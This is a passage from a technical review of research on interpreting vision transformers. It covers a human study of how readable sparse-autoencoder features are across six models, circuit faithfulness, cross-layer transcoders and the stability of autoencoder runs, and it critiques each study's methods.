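1. Train a TopK autoencoder with k = 38 on each network's last representation, using every patch token of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. This gave 3,840 directions for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others.
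2. Train a linear classifier on top of each network, and estimate each direction's importance for a prediction by multiplying its activation by its gradient.
3. Take one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and select the three most important directions for each network's prediction on it. Exclude any direction that is active on more than a tenth of all patches.

Each network had 1,677 trials, covering between 545 and 1,305 different directions. All six networks processed the same photographs, so the selected directions played comparable roles in each.

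For every direction, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, the nine photographs that activate the direction most, and heat maps of those photographs. The heat maps came from RISE, the random-masking method that Jia and colleagues used in their audit. One group then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the direction to be active. Another group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

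Colin and colleagues scored each click by its pixel's rank in the new photograph's heat map. The lowest pixel scores 0, a pixel at the map's mean scores 50, and the highest scores 100. For example, if 60 percent of the pixels lie below the mean, a click on a pixel that ranks above 90 percent of the others is three quarters of the way in rank from the mean to the top, so it scores 87.5.

They scored descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is the CLIP similarity between the text and crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

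| | ViT-B | ViT-S | CLIP | DINOv3 | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisability (clicks) | 86.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Plausibility | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.260 | 0.253 | 0.259 |
| Agreement | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.443 | 0.433 |
| Confidence | 3.61 | 3.43 | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B beats all four foundation models of the same size on both tasks. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were.

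The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the method used to make the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. SigLIP and DINOv2 still scored lowest.

The choice of features may also favour the supervised networks. The autoencoders were trained on ImageNet photographs, and the selected directions matter most for ImageNet classes. A network trained on those classes probably has directions that match them closely, and a feature such as "a dog's muzzle" is easy to find and name. Features that matter for a class also tend to lie on the main object, so someone who ignored the hints and clicked on the object would often score well. Colin and colleagues don't report a control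 without the hints, which would show how often this happens.

### Local features and broad categories

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that go with the scores. One is *locality*, which measures how far a direction's heat map concentrates on a small part of the image. For a map x with n pixels they computed

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. With four pixels, the map (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0.

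Across the six networks, average locality correlated at 0.91 with localisability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because when a heat map covers half a photograph, people struggle to tell what the highlighted parts have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, also fits the pattern, scoring almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task.

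If anything, the scoring scale works against local features, so it does not explain the link with localisability. In a concentrated map, most pixels lie below the mean. If 80 percent do, random clicks average 35 points, compared with 50 when half the pixels lie below the mean.

The other property is agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. On THINGS, a set of human judgments about the similarity of objects, this agreement correlated with all three scores at 0.84 or 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were weaker, between 0.6 and 0.71, and not significant. Agreement about fine differences, such as between two species of butterfly, showed no clear relation to the scores.

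Colin and colleagues tested about ten properties on only six networks, so one or two strong correlations could arise by chance. They describe the coefficients as rank correlations, but a rank correlation across six untied networks cannot fall between 0.89 and 0.94. The 0.91 is presumably an ordinary linear correlation, which a single unusual network can shift a good deal.

The small sample also weakens their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to capability. The correlation between plausibility and image segmentation accuracy was −0.77, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) but is hardly evidence that the two are independent.

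The study includes no convolutional networks, which is its main limitation for comparing them with transformers. The results show that training changes how readable a transformer's features are, but not whether a ResNet's directions would be easier or harder to read. The study also examines only the last representation of each network, where patch tokens may already have lost much of their local information.

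### Circuits built from directions

Learned directions also make it practical to trace how one feature contributes to another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes circuits, which are small sets of directions in successive layers that together produce a class score. To test a circuit, the group kept its directions and replaced all others with their median values. *Faithfulness* is the share of the class score that survives:

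(score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (normal score − score with nothing)

Faithfulness is the fraction of the gap between the score with nothing and the normal score that a circuit recovers on its own. If the score with nothing is 2, the normal score is 10 and the circuit alone gives 9, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5 percent. In a supervised ViT, faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes was 94.1 percent for circuits of directions and 61.4 percent for circuits of neurons.

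The group also repeated part of the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. In the second layer of the transformer, they found directions that each respond to curves at one angle and together cover all angles. For a direction that responds to the upper half of a curve, they traced a circuit in which contrasts between colours form lines and lines form curves, much as in InceptionV1. This is stronger evidence for shared features than similar pictures would be, because it compares how the detectors respond and how each network builds them. However, they traced only one circuit, and their method averages over tokens and skips the details of attention.

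Transcoders, which Ding and colleagues used to study abstract concepts, predict a feed-forward layer's output from the tokens that enter it. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a version for CLIP that predicts each layer's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢ Wᵢ→ⱼ, summed over all layers i up to j

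Here zᵢ contains the features active in layer i, and Wᵢ→ⱼ maps them to a contribution to layer j. Because the prediction is a sum, one can remove a layer's contribution and see what changes. The four most important of the 12 layers' contributions to the final representation were enough to recover CLIP's original accuracy.

The explanation is still long, because in two of the three versions that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained, up to 128 of 12,288 features are active for each token in each layer. The transcoders work best in later layers, or when they replace only the computation for the class token.

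A circuit can connect whole attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of learned directions. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) traces connections of this kind, which show where information travels but not what feature it carries.

### The same pictures, with the same problems

A direction is a list of numbers, so people still need pictures to interpret it. Participants in the six-model study saw a synthetic image, top-activating photographs and heat maps, the same kinds of picture researchers use for neurons. The synthetic image still depends on MACO's prior, and the nine top photographs still leave out weaker activations.

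The heat maps also pose a problem because RISE maps served as both the hints and the correct answers. A good score strictly means that someone can predict a RISE map. Every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points when HSIC maps provided the answers.

Besides examining pictures, Pach and colleagues changed a direction's activation and observed the effect. They attached an autoencoder to the CLIP network that processes images for LLaVA, a language model that can answer questions about pictures. When they strongly activated a direction for pencils, gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, it wrote about pencils. This confirms that the direction can convey the idea of a pencil to the language model, but not that the direction is active only for pencils or that LLaVA normally relies on it.

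### What depends on the autoencoder

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same network can find different directions. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their six networks and counted a direction as stable if its cosine similarity to any direction in the second autoencoder was above 0.5. They also measured how much of the variance in the activations each original autoencoder reproduced.

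| | ViT-B | ViT-S | CLIP | DINOv3 | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable directions (%) | 80.4 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 76.6 | 83.7 |
| Variance reproduced (%) | 71.5 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 82.1 | 89.6 | 80.2 |

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. That is far closer than two random directions in 768 dimensions would be, but "stable" directions can still differ considerably. Even by this loose standard, about half the directions in CLIP and DINOv3 did not reappear. A direction that doesn't reappear in a second run may still describe the network's activations usefully, but we can't call it one of the network's own features.

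This problem affects the comparison between networks less. When Colin and colleagues restricted the analysis to stable directions, no network's localisability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored higher than the other four.

Reconstruction error is harder to dismiss. For the supervised ViT-B, which had the most readable directions, the autoencoder did not reconstruct more than a quarter of the variance. The missing part could be noise, or features too rare or too entangled for 38 active directions to capture. Participants never saw pictures of it, so the score of 86 applies only to what the autoencoder reconstructed.

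Making the directions easier to read can make the reconstruction worse. In CLIP, Pach and colleagues found that allowing fewer active directions per image (a smaller k) raised the directions' readability scores. But with one active direction, the autoencoder reproduced only 31 percent of the variance, compared with 67 percent for 20 directions and 75 percent for 50. Two networks tested at the same k can therefore differ in measured readability simply because that k suits one better. A fairer comparison would test each network at several values of k and compare the results at equal reconstruction error.
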